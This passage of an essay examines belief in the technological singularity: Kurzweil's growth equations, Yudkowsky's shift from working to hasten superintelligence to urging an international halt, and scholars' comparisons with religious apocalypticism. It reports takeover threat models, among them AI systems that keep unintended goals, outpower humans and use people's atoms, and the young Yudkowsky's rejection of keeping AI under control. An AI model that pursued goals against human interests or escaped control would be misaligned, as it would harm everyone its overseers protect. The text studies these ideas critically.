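Kurzweil's strongest evidence for inevitability was that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed his curve. People kept improving computers under very different conditions, which is a good reason to expect them to continue, but it doesn't show that the improvement would have continued if they had stopped paying for it. During the Second World War, governments paid for some of the first electronic computers to help win the war.

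His own equations make growth depend on that choice, because they include *N*, the money people spend. He assumed that it rises exponentially. If it falls instead, so that *N* = exp(−*nt*), the same integration gives *W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*n*)(1 − exp(−*nt*))], which levels off. When *k* is 0.2, knowledge never exceeds 7.4 times its starting value if spending shrinks by about 10% a year, but it grows without limit if spending grows at that rate.

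In recent years, AI computing power has grown more through higher spending than through better chips. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose sixteenfold while performance per dollar rose two and a half times, so the computing power bought each quarter grew about fortyfold, mostly because companies decided to buy more chips. They may well keep buying more, since they expect to profit and fear falling behind, but their past purchases don't guarantee that they will.

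Von Foerster's population curve also described the combined effect of many human decisions. It fitted nearly two thousand years of data, far more than anyone has for computers. It stopped fitting because people in one country after another began to have fewer children, not because of a war, a famine or a law of physics.

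## Eliezer Yudkowsky, from a singularity that cannot be avoided to a call to stop it

Like Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky once thought nobody could stop the singularity, but he based this on his beliefs about intelligent species rather than on a curve. In 1998, while still in his teens, he said in the Extropians' debate that nobody could avoid it. In 2000 he co-founded an institute to bring it about sooner. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book that asked governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. He also wrote at length about why he changed his mind, so his case helps to distinguish the belief that the singularity is inevitable from the belief that it will save people.

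### "It happens to everyone"

Yudkowsky wrote his 1998 contribution as a list of facts, though he remarked that English has no word for "informed guess". The first was that the singularity "happens to everyone and it will happen to us". He wrote that every intelligent species in the cosmos passes through savagery, civilisation and science into a singularity, unless it destroys itself first. In his view, one species in a thousand might be able to delay it for a long time, but humans are too competitive to do so, and trying would only make extinction more likely.

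Yudkowsky had no evidence about other intelligent species, because nobody has observed any. Two years later he admitted that he could think of no fate for such species, from complete success to complete failure, that would explain why we see no sign of them.

He wrote that in the final stage, machines would rebuild themselves in a loop that might take a fraction of a second, and he called this stage "the Techno-Rapture or Final Dawn". Much of what he wrote resembles belief in the Rapture, though the name sounds half joking.

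| Feature | Yudkowsky in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Imminent date | Between 2005 and 2030, though he would not be surprised if it came tomorrow |
| Total break | Human bodies, society and even physics "will evaporate" |
| Rescuer | Machines that work out what is good, and may or may not spare people |
| Saved group | None, since the same thing happens to everyone |
| End to death | Possible, along with "godhood", but not certain |

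The machines Yudkowsky described are closer to a judge than to a saviour. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity, and that he did not know whether the machines would improve people or take them apart for spare atoms. If they did exterminate people, he wrote, they would have reasons so compelling that the victims would agree if they could understand them.

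He trusted the judge because of an argument that he later reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of essays about his younger self. It runs roughly like this:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility makes no difference to any decision.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they do not know what it is.
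4. Philosophers have failed to find it for 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for human beings.
5. A superintelligence could solve it, so people should build one.

An example with invented numbers shows where this goes wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing matters. In another 25% of cases, some things matter and the machine will pursue them, for a gain of 100. In the remaining 25%, some things matter and the machine will be indifferent to them, for a loss of 100. Step 2 correctly removes the first possibility, but the other two cancel out, so the argument gives no reason to build the machine.

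Yudkowsky overlooked the possibility of an indifferent machine because he assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. He reconstructed this reasoning from memory, saying that rereading his old work was too painful, but his memory seems accurate here because the 1998 text contains the same reasoning. He considered in that text that morality might come from evolution rather than logic, in which case he "could be suicidally wrong", but he gave priority to the view that it came from logic.

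This trust led him to reject Good's condition for the last invention, that the machine be docile enough to keep under control. Yudkowsky thought it "a hideously bad idea" to give an AI arbitrary goals, even as a safety measure, and advised programmers never to try to control one except with "truthful logic".

Even so, Yudkowsky did not just wait for the singularity. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target, not a prediction. "The Singularity is when we make it," he wrote. This is consistent with his first fact if people decide when the singularity comes but not whether it does. Someone who believes this has a reason to hurry, particularly if he thinks, as Yudkowsky did, that a war fought with molecular machines might destroy everyone first.

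### Becoming a partisan

Yudkowsky spent the next two years trying to get believers in the singularity to work towards it. A mailing list for Singularitarians opened in March 1999, and its founding notice, *LIST: Singularitarians*, invited members to pool their time, brains, influence and money. On 1 January 2000 he published *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed an institution to carry out the work. In the announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, he set a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon". The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed in July.

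In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), which has the same date as the plan, Yudkowsky redefined the word "Singularitarian". It had simply meant someone who believed in the Singularity, and he changed it to mean "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity".

He also tried to keep religion out of his account of the singularity, which he defined as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He used "natural" to mean that it happens because people make it happen. He did not want readers to think of it as destiny, something "fated to happen regardless of what we do". He allowed religious motives as long as they did not affect the engineering, but said that anyone who wanted to bring about Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist".

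Yudkowsky had thus addressed the problem of passive believers two years before More warned about it. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who treats the singularity as a personal goal and would carry on alone if all the others died in a trucking accident. He also ruled out a saved group by requiring Singularitarians to be willing to share whatever fate awaited most of humanity. Someone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind did not qualify.

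Yudkowsky conceded, though, that for now his readers' activism might consist "simply of waiting for something to do".

Meanwhile, his hope of rescue grew stronger. He now described a possible "Apotheosis", in which everyone would go on growing in mind and personality for ever. He noted that 150,000 people die every day and wrote that he could face this, along with child abuse, torture and old age, because he was working to stop all of it permanently. He insisted that it could "never be a promise". But the work had already relieved him of the ordinary guilt of living comfortably while others suffer, and he recommended it to others for that reason. He still hoped for salvation, but he now worked for it instead of waiting, much as progressive millennialists thought they had to help build God's kingdom.

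Yudkowsky still argued that someone would inevitably create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that "we can only choose which will come first". Delay, he thought, would condemn people now living to die of old age, and a ban would leave the research to terrorists and rogue states. He also expected that politicians who were persuaded to regulate one dangerous technology would soon regulate AI as well. He compared steering the future by suppressing technologies to steering a car "by shooting out the tires", though he wanted governments to keep weapons such as nuclear bombs from spreading.

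### A man with an idea and people with a cause

In June 2002, Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil only predicted the singularity and did not try to influence it. His explanation was that Kurzweil thinks he has won when the audience believes the singularity will happen. If Kurzweil said that a certain action would make it more likely or more beneficial, he would be admitting that it might fail or go wrong without that action, so he would see any such suggestion as a hole in his case.

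This explains well why people who argue for inevitability might discourage action without meaning to. But a forecaster can say that people could make the singularity come sooner, or make it safer, and still hold that it will come. Kurzweil had also told More in February that technology might go badly wrong on the way, which is the sort of admission Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil could not make.

Yudkowsky suspected that he and Kurzweil were not discussing the same event. He had asked Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil replied that they were another reason to expect Moore's law "to remain on course". Yudkowsky took this to mean that Kurzweil was defending ordinary progress and calling it the singularity, with superhuman minds as one more product of industry. He granted that the publicity probably did some good. But he called Kurzweil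 "a man with an idea" and his own circle "people with a cause", and he wanted Kurzweil to pay for research or use his next book to urge students to enter the relevant professions.

Yudkowsky later said, however, that he had been making a mistake similar to the one he attributed to Kurzweil. He was working hard for the singularity but did not really believe it could go wrong.

### "Nature was allowed to kill me"

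Yudkowsky's views changed in two steps. Within a year of founding the institute, he began to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be benevolent unless its designers made it so. He took up the problem in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He still opposed giving up the research, and marked "Relinquishment" with a minus sign in its table of contents.

The second step came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, written in 2008, Yudkowsky recalls looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realising what they would have done if they had worked. Until then he had believed that if humanity survived long enough, the singularity would happen and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". He had acknowledged the problem of benevolence, but he had not felt that anyone could fail to solve it. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people and still doesn't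 wear a seat belt. This is the same gap between belief and behaviour that More had noticed in people who hoped to live for centuries but did not exercise.

Yudkowsky concluded that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he followed the rules of science, meant well and had the best project in the field. He decided to stop and tell people he was not ready to write code, although this lowered his standing among researchers who admired working programs.

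Four days after that essay, Yudkowsky published *Beyond the Reach of God*, in which he examined where the false confidence had come from. He had grown up in an Orthodox Jewish family and remembered sensing in early childhood that God would step in before anything became too terrible. He had long since stopped believing in God but had gone on thinking that the extinction of humanity "was not allowed". He wrote that people can believe in a divine plan without believing in God, and gave Karl Marx as an example.

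Yudkowsky tried to break the habit by imagining a universe that runs on the simple rules of a computer simulation. Each state follows from the one before, and nothing checks whether the result is fair. In such a universe, a tyrant can torture innocent people and live happily, and a disease can wipe out a species without teaching anyone a lesson. He pointed out that the real universe works the same way.

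More and Sandberg had suspected believers in the singularity of this kind of thinking, and Yudkowsky, one of the most committed believers, confirmed it about himself. His confession is evidence that some people held the belief for bad reasons, though one man's memory can't show how many did. People who describe a conversion also tend to exaggerate how wrong they used to be, but the 1998 text supports his account.

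Giving up that confidence changed what Yudkowsky expected of machines. To explain why intelligence does not make a machine kind, he later used the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse the pill because he does not want people to die and knows what it would lead him to do. For the same reason, a machine that can rewrite itself would tend to keep the goals it started with, so becoming more intelligent would not make it care about people if it started out indifferent to them.

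In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised the institute's position in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute held that a machine far more intelligent than people would reshape the world to suit its goals and nobody could stop it, so its goals had to be reasonably compatible with what people want. The institute had begun by trying to make the singularity come sooner, and was now trying to make sure that people survived it. Yudkowsky still expected superintelligence, but he no longer thought that only one outcome was possible.

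### The call for a halt

By 2025 Yudkowsky had also given up the idea that superintelligence must arrive. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), argue that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. They add that they are not exaggerating. The book was on the New York Times bestseller list within three weeks.

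Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts from the fact that developers "grow" modern AI systems by training them rather than writing out their goals line by line. They expect sufficiently intelligent systems to develop goals of their own that conflict with human interests. As India's World's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains, the danger is that people are made of atoms the machines could use for something else, not that the machines would hate anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say a contest between humans and such machines "wouldn't even be close". They also tell a story of how extinction might happen, which they present as one possible path among many, not as a forecast.

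They want an immediate halt under an international treaty, with inspectors monitoring large clusters of AI chips as they now monitor nuclear facilities. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on such a treaty, argues that it has to cover the whole world because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. The talk also argues that the treaty has to start early, because researchers may need a long time to make AI safe, while a plan in which American companies stay just ahead of China might give them only a couple of months.

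In 2000 Yudkowsky argued that bans only hand a technology to outlaws. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, he and Soares agree that some countries might be reckless enough to go ahead, so they say the treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement. They think the main uncertainty is whether world leaders will come to believe in the danger, and they see nothing unrealistic about stopping if leaders do.

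In the earlier example of two governments, the choice to build depends heavily on that belief. Without any danger, each scored 3 if both held back, 4 if it built alone, 2 if both built and 1 if only its rival built. If both believe that building by either would carry a 90% chance of losing everything, every score except the 3 falls to a tenth of its value. A government that builds then gains 0.1 if its rival also builds, but loses 2.6 if its rival would have held back. It should therefore hold back if it sees even a 4% chance that its rival will do the same. If both put the danger at 50%, that threshold rises to one in three. A government that puts the danger at 10% will build regardless of what its rival does.

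So Yudkowsky's two positions on bans are less contradictory than they look. When he thought superintelligence would probably do what was right, he thought the reward for building it was so great that someone was bound to do it. He now thinks no one would gain from building it. But a treaty among frightened governments can still fail if one government isn't frightened, and in that case its success depends on enforcement. Inspectors can find huge collections of chips more easily than they could have found a few programmers in 2000. That advantage will shrink if people learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

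### Objections to the book

Much of the criticism concerns how certain the conclusion is. The sympathetic *Book Review* accepts the argument but would put "probably" before "dies". Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book but said he was sceptical that current AI development would lead to extinction. He still thought its proposals for guardrails deserved serious consideration.

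More's objection from 1998 also applies, since slow organisations may give people time to notice that something is wrong and correct it. The conclusion that everyone dies depends on either the machine becoming too powerful to stop before anyone sees the danger, or people seeing the danger and failing to act. More's objection is weaker if companies and governments have already handed over much of their work to AI, because the machine would then control many of the organisations that would otherwise slow it down.

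Yudkowsky's history is another reason for caution, since he was once just as sure of the opposite. When he described his old mistakes in 2008, a reader called Cormac asked how much they had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and said he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure.

A halt can be justified without certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. About 60 million people die each year, so if a superintelligence that turned out well would cure ageing and disease at once, a twenty-year halt could result in up to 1.2 billion deaths that it would have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the halt is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 15 percentage points. A reader who finds "everyone dies" far too confident could still believe a halt would lower the risk by that much,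 but one who puts the risk at 5% should reject a twenty-year halt on these terms. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a halt for a much smaller reduction in risk.

### Did the saviour become a destroyer?

The simplest religious reading of Yudkowsky's career is that he kept his belief in an apocalypse but now expects the machine to kill everyone instead of solving every problem. Journalists have encouraged this reading with headlines such as Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025), above a report in which Soares warns that time is running out.

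*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of extinction risk, suggests that implicit religious stories lead people to overrate the danger from AI compared with climate change. That is possible, and Yudkowsky found a similar influence on his own thinking. But in his case the religious story had made him underrate the danger, so such stories do not always raise people's estimates of the risk.

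The reading is also wrong about what changed. In 1998 Yudkowsky already thought that the machines might take people apart for their atoms. In the *Principles* he even argued that a singularity certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal worth sharing, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. He later gave up his faith that such an outcome would be right.

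The book keeps two of the five features, a total break and a sense that the danger is close. It has no saved group, and its machine doesn't rescue anyone or cure death. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), this is a real difference from millenarian movements, which expected Christ to turn society into a permanent utopia, although the effects on believers' minds are remarkably similar. An essay for the Social Science Research Council notes that in Jewish and Christian visions of the end, as in the hopeful stories about AI, the upheaval comes before a new Eden. In the book, nothing good follows the upheaval. In 2008, Yudkowsky had still hoped that a well-made superintelligence might one day make the universe fairer, but he said that people would have to get there without anyone's protection.

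His defenders can also reply that he is giving a warning, not a prophecy. A doctor who tells a patient that certain pills would kill her is not predicting her death, and hopes she never takes them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the situation is "not hopeless" and that people can still prevent the machine's creation. This contradicts the 1998 claim that the singularity will happen whatever people do. Their position is also incompatible with being More's passive believer, who relies on others to build the machine, because they argue that the machine would kill him.

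The reply answers the comparison with the Rapture, which nobody can prevent, but not every comparison with religion. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will be overthrown in forty days. They repent, and God spares them. Unlike Jonah, who had a message from God, Yudkowsky gives an argument about how developers train machines, which other people can examine and reject.

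Its conclusion is hard to test, though. If governments agree to a halt and everyone lives, nobody will learn whether the halt was necessary. If someone builds a superintelligence and people survive, the title will be proved false, unless the builders used methods sufficiently unlike "current techniques". But researchers can study earlier steps in the argument, such as whether trained systems develop goals their developers did not intend, in machines too weak to kill anyone.

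## Comparisons with Christian belief about the end of the world

Yudkowsky traced part of his early confidence to a childhood belief in God, but his memory is evidence about only one person. Scholars of religion have instead compared the books that popularized the singularity with Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. Robert Geraci, Oliver Krüger and James Hughes all find a real similarity, but they disagree about where it came from and how it affects believers.

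### Geraci's comparison

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a new, heavenly one, and expect God to purify their bodies so that they can live there. Geraci argued that popular science books about robots and AI contain the same three elements and give them the authority of science.

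Geraci's ancient sources include 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. In these texts, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and found a kingdom free of it. Because sin taints human beings, they will need glorified, angelic bodies to live there. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) names four main modern texts: Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

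In these books, the human body is the problem. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Once machines far surpass human intelligence, people escape these limits by uploading their minds, or copying them from the brain into a computer, and live on as software in a virtual world. Future minds also bring back the dead by simulating them so accurately that Moravec and Kurzweil would count the copies as the same people.

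For his book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci also looked for people who believed this, interviewing roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before, though many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*. In a survey he advertised on a robotics website and elsewhere, 30% of robot enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind. Keen readers may have been more likely to answer, and those who had read such a book didn't necessarily believe it. Geraci says that Western robotics research doesn't depend on these promises.

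Geraci found more influence in politics. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in favour of a bill on nanotechnology research, which became law in December 2003. William Sims Bainbridge, who directed a programme at the National Science Foundation, was a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that hoped to make uploading possible. Such lobbying and organising is hard to reconcile with waiting for rescue. Geraci does not treat the likeness to Christian belief as a refutation, but he is concerned that hidden theology may determine which research gets money, "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions".

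Geraci based his pattern mainly on four books by two men who both promise immortality. Good, Vinge and Chalmers are not among his principal authors. Even within the group he studied, the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains. Geraci has therefore described a genre, and his description may not fit other forecasts.

### How well each feature fits

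The table combines Geraci's three elements with the date, break, rescuer, saved group and end to death found in belief in the Rapture. Hughes quotes the phrases about a rupture and about slow Earth in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman quotes the phrase about God in *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?* (2008). The other phrases come from Geraci, except for Kurzweil's title.

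| Feature | In Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief | In a singularity text |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Evil makes good people suffer | Moravec on death: "wanton loss of knowledge and function" |
| Imminent date | God will act soon | Kurzweil's title: *The Singularity Is Near* |
| Total break | The present age ends | Kurzweil: "a rupture in the fabric of human history" |
| New world | A kingdom free of evil | Moravec: "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought" |
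| New bodies and an end to death | Glorified bodies that do not decay | Kurzweil: "a virtual body will do just fine" |
| Rescuer | God | Kurzweil on an intelligent universe: "about as close to God as I can imagine" |
| Saved group | The righteous | Moravec's warning to "humans who dally too long on slow Earth" |

Alienation is the weakest of the parallels. In 4 Ezra, Ezra asks why God lets the wicked prosper while his own people suffer, which is a complaint about injustice. Moravec complains that knowledge disappears when people die, a loss that in his account is nobody's fault. Both believe that something about present life is intolerable, but most reformers and inventors believe that too.

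Christianity and belief in the singularity also differ about the future of the body. Zimmerman points out that Paul hoped the human body would be redeemed, whereas Kurzweil expects people to abandon it. Some Christian theologians therefore compare transhumanists with the Gnostics, who regarded the body as the corrupt work of an evil god. If these theologians are right, belief in the singularity is closer to the Gnostic heresy than to Paul's Christianity.

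Moravec does describe a saved group, and the joke about a "rapture of the nerds" depends on it. He expects machines to spread through space and compete for materials, and writes that anything that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten". Hughes sees this as "Tribulations and damnation for the late adopters". But nobody in Moravec's account is judged for what they have done, as the dead are in Revelation, and a selfish person who leaves Earth early does better than a generous one who stays. His division between those who keep up and those who don't is closer to ordinary worries about inequality, since money and speed would decide who was safe.

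No one in these books intends the outcome as God does. Geraci treats inevitable technological evolution as the counterpart of God's plan. Both are deterministic, but God can also promise people a good outcome. Geraci cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's suggestion that physics itself may lead to superintelligence, but physical laws don't guarantee that the result will be good for people. Kurzweil comes closer to a divine purpose, because he thinks evolution moves towards greater intelligence, beauty and love, qualities that believers say God has without limit. Most transhumanists seem to leave God out. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, more than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment, not from "divine intervention, grace, or redemption".

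In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci grants that Moravec and Kurzweil point to actual technological achievements as evidence, which he considers at least more promising than relying on a religious vision. He adds that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true.

Religious forecasters have given many dates, so willingness to give one doesn't distinguish them from people who predict the singularity. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey reasoned that all the prophecies could come true within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. After 1988, another interpreter could read the same verses differently and choose a new date. Kurzweil's failed forecast of how much computing power $1,000 would buy left less room for reinterpretation, because anyone could compare it with the price of chips. His larger claims are harder to check, because no measurement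 today could show, for example, that the universe will one day become conscious.

A bigger difference is that some believers in the singularity think it could end terribly. Believers in the Rapture may dread the disasters that follow it, but they are certain that the ending will be good. According to Hughes, nearly all religious myths of destruction lead to something better. Even after Ragnarok, the Norse catastrophe in which gods and humans are defeated, a new earth appears and the few survivors live in peace. Belief in an ending with no redemption became popular only in more secular times, especially after the invention of nuclear weapons. Vinge and the later Yudkowsky share this fear, because they think a superintelligence might kill everyone and leave nothing better behind. Kurzweil admits the danger, but Hughes still considers him uniformly utopian.

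Endless life alone may also not give religious people what they want. Sławkowski-Rode (2024), in *Transhumanism, Immortality, and Transcendence*, argues that transhumanists misunderstand the hope for an afterlife. In his view, death threatens the objectivity of the meanings and values around which people organise their lives, and living for ever does not remove that threat. Someone who doubts that anything matters could go on doubting it however long they lived.

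The comparison therefore works best for Moravec and Kurzweil, from whom Geraci drew the pattern, although even their accounts of the future have no judge. It fits Vinge's more guarded essay much less well.

### Where the likeness came from

In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract from a later book, Geraci writes that the salvation promised by science and technology "has its roots in Christian theology". As evidence that religion shapes ideas about machines, he contrasts the West with Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in rocks, rivers and manufactured objects, and when Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. In Japan, popular writing about robots presents them as a welcome part of ordinary life, and has much less about people escaping into them.

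The contrast fits his theory, but Japan and the United States differ in far more than religion. Hughes also gives an example that counts against tracing these hopes to Christianity alone. Buddhist scriptures foretell that after an apocalyptic war, people will build a civilisation of billions who live for thousands of years. They will marry at 500 on average, and wishing trees in the public squares will supply whatever they need. The hope for long life and effortless abundance evidently does not depend on the Book of Revelation. Geraci admits that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload minds by studying ancient Christianity.

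Krüger, a German scholar of religion, gives a longer and more mixed history in *Virtual Immortality* (2021), which includes a chapter titled "Secular Progress and Christian Salvation History". He distinguishes transhumanism, a movement to extend human lives and abilities, from "technological posthumanism", whose thinkers expect machines to succeed humanity. He traces their ideas to Enlightenment hopes of progress, theories of evolution, eugenics, plans to settle space and the physics of entropy, as well as to Christian thought. Krüger acknowledges the religious elements but does not classify either movement as a religion.

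He also discusses "Promethean shame", the philosopher Günther Anders's term for the inferiority people feel beside their own perfect and durable machines. This could explain the alienation in Moravec's books without any inheritance from Christianity. A clerk who watches a computer do a year's sums in a second may come to despise his own slow brain, whatever his religious background.

The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, another of Krüger's subjects, took evolution from biology and made it part of his theology. He thought human minds would join in a layer of thought around the Earth and finally unite with God at an "Omega Point". According to Hughes, the futurist John Smart compares Teilhard's scheme with his own forecast of a global brain, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has used the name "Omega" for the singularity. In this case religious writing did influence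 ideas about the singularity, but that writing had already borrowed from science.

In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress came from Judaism and Christianity. In his view, the ancient Greeks saw events as repeating in cycles, while Jews and Christians saw history as a single story moving towards a goal. Modern thinkers such as Condorcet, Comte and Marx kept the idea of a goal but dropped God. Löwith meant this as a criticism, because he thought only faith could justify confidence in where history was going, and believers in progress had given up that faith.

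Hans Blumenberg disputed the view that the idea of progress is secularised Christian theology in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that in Christian teaching about the end, an event breaks into history from outside, whereas people who believe in progress extend into the future something they already find at work in every period. He traced the idea of progress instead to astronomers, who had learned that they could correct and add to observations made over many generations, and to modern writers, who had disputed whether ancient works of art must remain models for ever. He thought anyone who calls progress secularised theology has to identify what passed from one to the other.

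Blumenberg still had to explain why theories of progress often sound religious. He argued that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for. When its answer lost authority, people kept asking, and thinkers stretched the modest idea of progress to provide a new one. In his view, these theories resemble Christianity because they address the same question, not because they inherited its doctrine.

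By Blumenberg's first test, the singularity is a form of progress, because engineers would bring it about from within history. Every term in Kurzweil's equations stands for something people do or buy. Blumenberg also argued that modern theories of progress tried to answer questions inherited from Christianity, and this fits Kurzweil well. A forecast about computing power need not mention the purpose of the universe, but Kurzweil writes that "we are central, after all", because human technology will spread until it transforms all matter. This answers an old religious question about humanity's place in creation, and his curves support it less than any other part of his case.

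The dispute affects what "secular eschatology" can mean. If Löwith is right, using the phrase explains where a belief came from and implies that its confidence is borrowed. If Blumenberg is right, the phrase describes only the belief's structure, and a critic who wants to show inheritance needs evidence about particular people, such as Yudkowsky's memory of trusting God to step in. Kurzweil suggested a third possibility to More, that people long for salvation in order to anticipate the singularity, which would make religion the imitation. It is safer to use the phrase only for the belief's structure, because the evidence for inheritance varies so much between authors.

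### Which kinds of millennialism make people passive

Hughes is more interested in what believers think they can do than in origins. He uses three terms from Christian theology to sort millennial beliefs by the part people play in bringing about the better world, and finds secular examples of each type.

| Kind of belief | How the better world comes | What is left for people to do | Hughes's secular example |
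|---|---|---|---|
| Premillennialism | After disasters, through a power beyond human control | Save as many souls as possible | Marxists who expect capitalism to destroy itself |
| Amillennialism | It has already begun, through a church or movement | Support the institution | Communists abroad who thought Stalin's or Mao's rule was paradise |
| Post-millennialism | Through specific human accomplishments | Build it | Leninists who think a revolutionary party must lead the workers |

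Premillennialists, who include believers in the Rapture, are generally fatalists about the timing and the outcome. Postmillennialists have the strongest reason to act, but they don't always act well. They include Christians who campaigned against slavery and movements that want to impose Christian rule.

Hughes writes that most believers in the singularity treat technological innovation as independent of human choice, and dismiss wars, bans, energy crises and incompetence as unlikely to stop it. In this respect they resemble premillennialists. But Kurzweil expects steady progress through ordinary human work, with no period of disasters first, as a postmillennialist would. In 2000, Yudkowsky was much closer to postmillennialism, with his plan, his institute and his target date. Someone who says that the singularity has already begun sounds more like an amillennialist.

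Fatalism about the end doesn't always make people idle. Hughes counts the American preacher Pat Robertson as a premillennialist, and Robertson ran for president. A person may think that God alone will decide when the world ends and still care a great deal about who governs until then. Similarly, a believer who thinks nobody can stop the singularity may campaign over who will control it. More's warning applies to people who think that because the event is inevitable, nothing they do about it matters.

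Hughes lists four errors that millennial thinking encourages: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalist passivity, and messianism, the belief that a particular person, group or project has a unique role in securing the good outcome. He argues that people who make any of them underestimate what they could achieve through politics. This adds to More's warning, because a messianist may work hard and still do nothing to win public support for a policy. Hughes has described Yudkowsky's institute as messianic because its members hoped that a small group would build a friendly machine to protect everyone else. By that standard, Yudkowsky corrected the error when he began asking governments for a treaty.

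Hughes doesn't want people to give up millennial feeling, because he thinks it can overcome inertia. His best example is the Year 2000 problem. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and experts feared that on 1 January 2000 the computers running power stations and air traffic would treat the year as 1900. Some Christians saw the problem as a sign of the end of the world, and some secular people bought generators, guns and food. Hundreds of thousands of engineers repaired old software, and organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars. The day passed quietly, and many analysts credit the repairs, though Hughes accepts that the amount spent may not have been right.

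In More's view, a firm date would make people more passive, but in this case it had the opposite effect. People knew when the danger would arrive and which programs to fix, and nobody could postpone the deadline. Those who expect a rescue on a certain date have no such list of repairs. The effect of a date probably depends on whether it marks a threat people can remove or a benefit that others will deliver. One example can't settle this, and Hughes offers history and classification but does not measure what believers do.

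### Religious transhumanists

Some transhumanists accept the comparison with religion and don't find it damaging. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, one of the largest transhumanist groups, published a list of parallels in 2006. It matched the Millennium with the singularity, and the resurrection of the body with technology that might extend life indefinitely. The comparison is unusually easy for Mormons to accept because Joseph Smith, who founded their church, taught in 1844 that human beings can become gods. The 2006 document also suggests that transfiguration and resurrection may be "ordinances for us to perform for each other".

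Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the association, agreed with the warnings in Hughes's chapter and restated the four errors for Mormons in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008). Against fatalism, he wrote that too many Mormons assume the terrible prophecies about the Millennium must come true, and that scripture gives grounds for reading them as warnings of events people should work to prevent. Against messianism, he wrote that everyone, Mormon or not, is called to act as a saviour to others.

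This answers More's worry more directly than Kurzweil did, because believers can't leave salvation to "the work of others" if it is also their own duty. Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, went further and presented religion as a cure for passivity. Replying to the critic Dale Carrico, he also rejected absolutes and determinism, but argued that myth and beauty will "move the person that would otherwise halt apathetically". He gave no evidence that religious transhumanists do more than secular ones. The association's list also includes the belief that the period of change is imminent, and a Mormon who trusts God to keep his promises may feel less urgency than Cannon wants.

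Giulio Prisco, an Italian writer who trained as a physicist, founded the Turing Church to bring science and religion together. In *Tales of the Turing Church*, he hopes that people will spread among the stars, find or become godlike beings and eventually use advanced science to resurrect the dead. This might take far longer than a lifetime, so his hope doesn't depend on a singularity by 2045, and it gives him good reason to support science and space travel now. But the long timescale also makes it easier to leave the work to others. If distant descendants can bring everyone back, a person who did nothing for the project can hope to be resurrected along with those who devoted their lives to it. On this view, the man in More's example who neglects his health would lose little if he died before the cure arrived.

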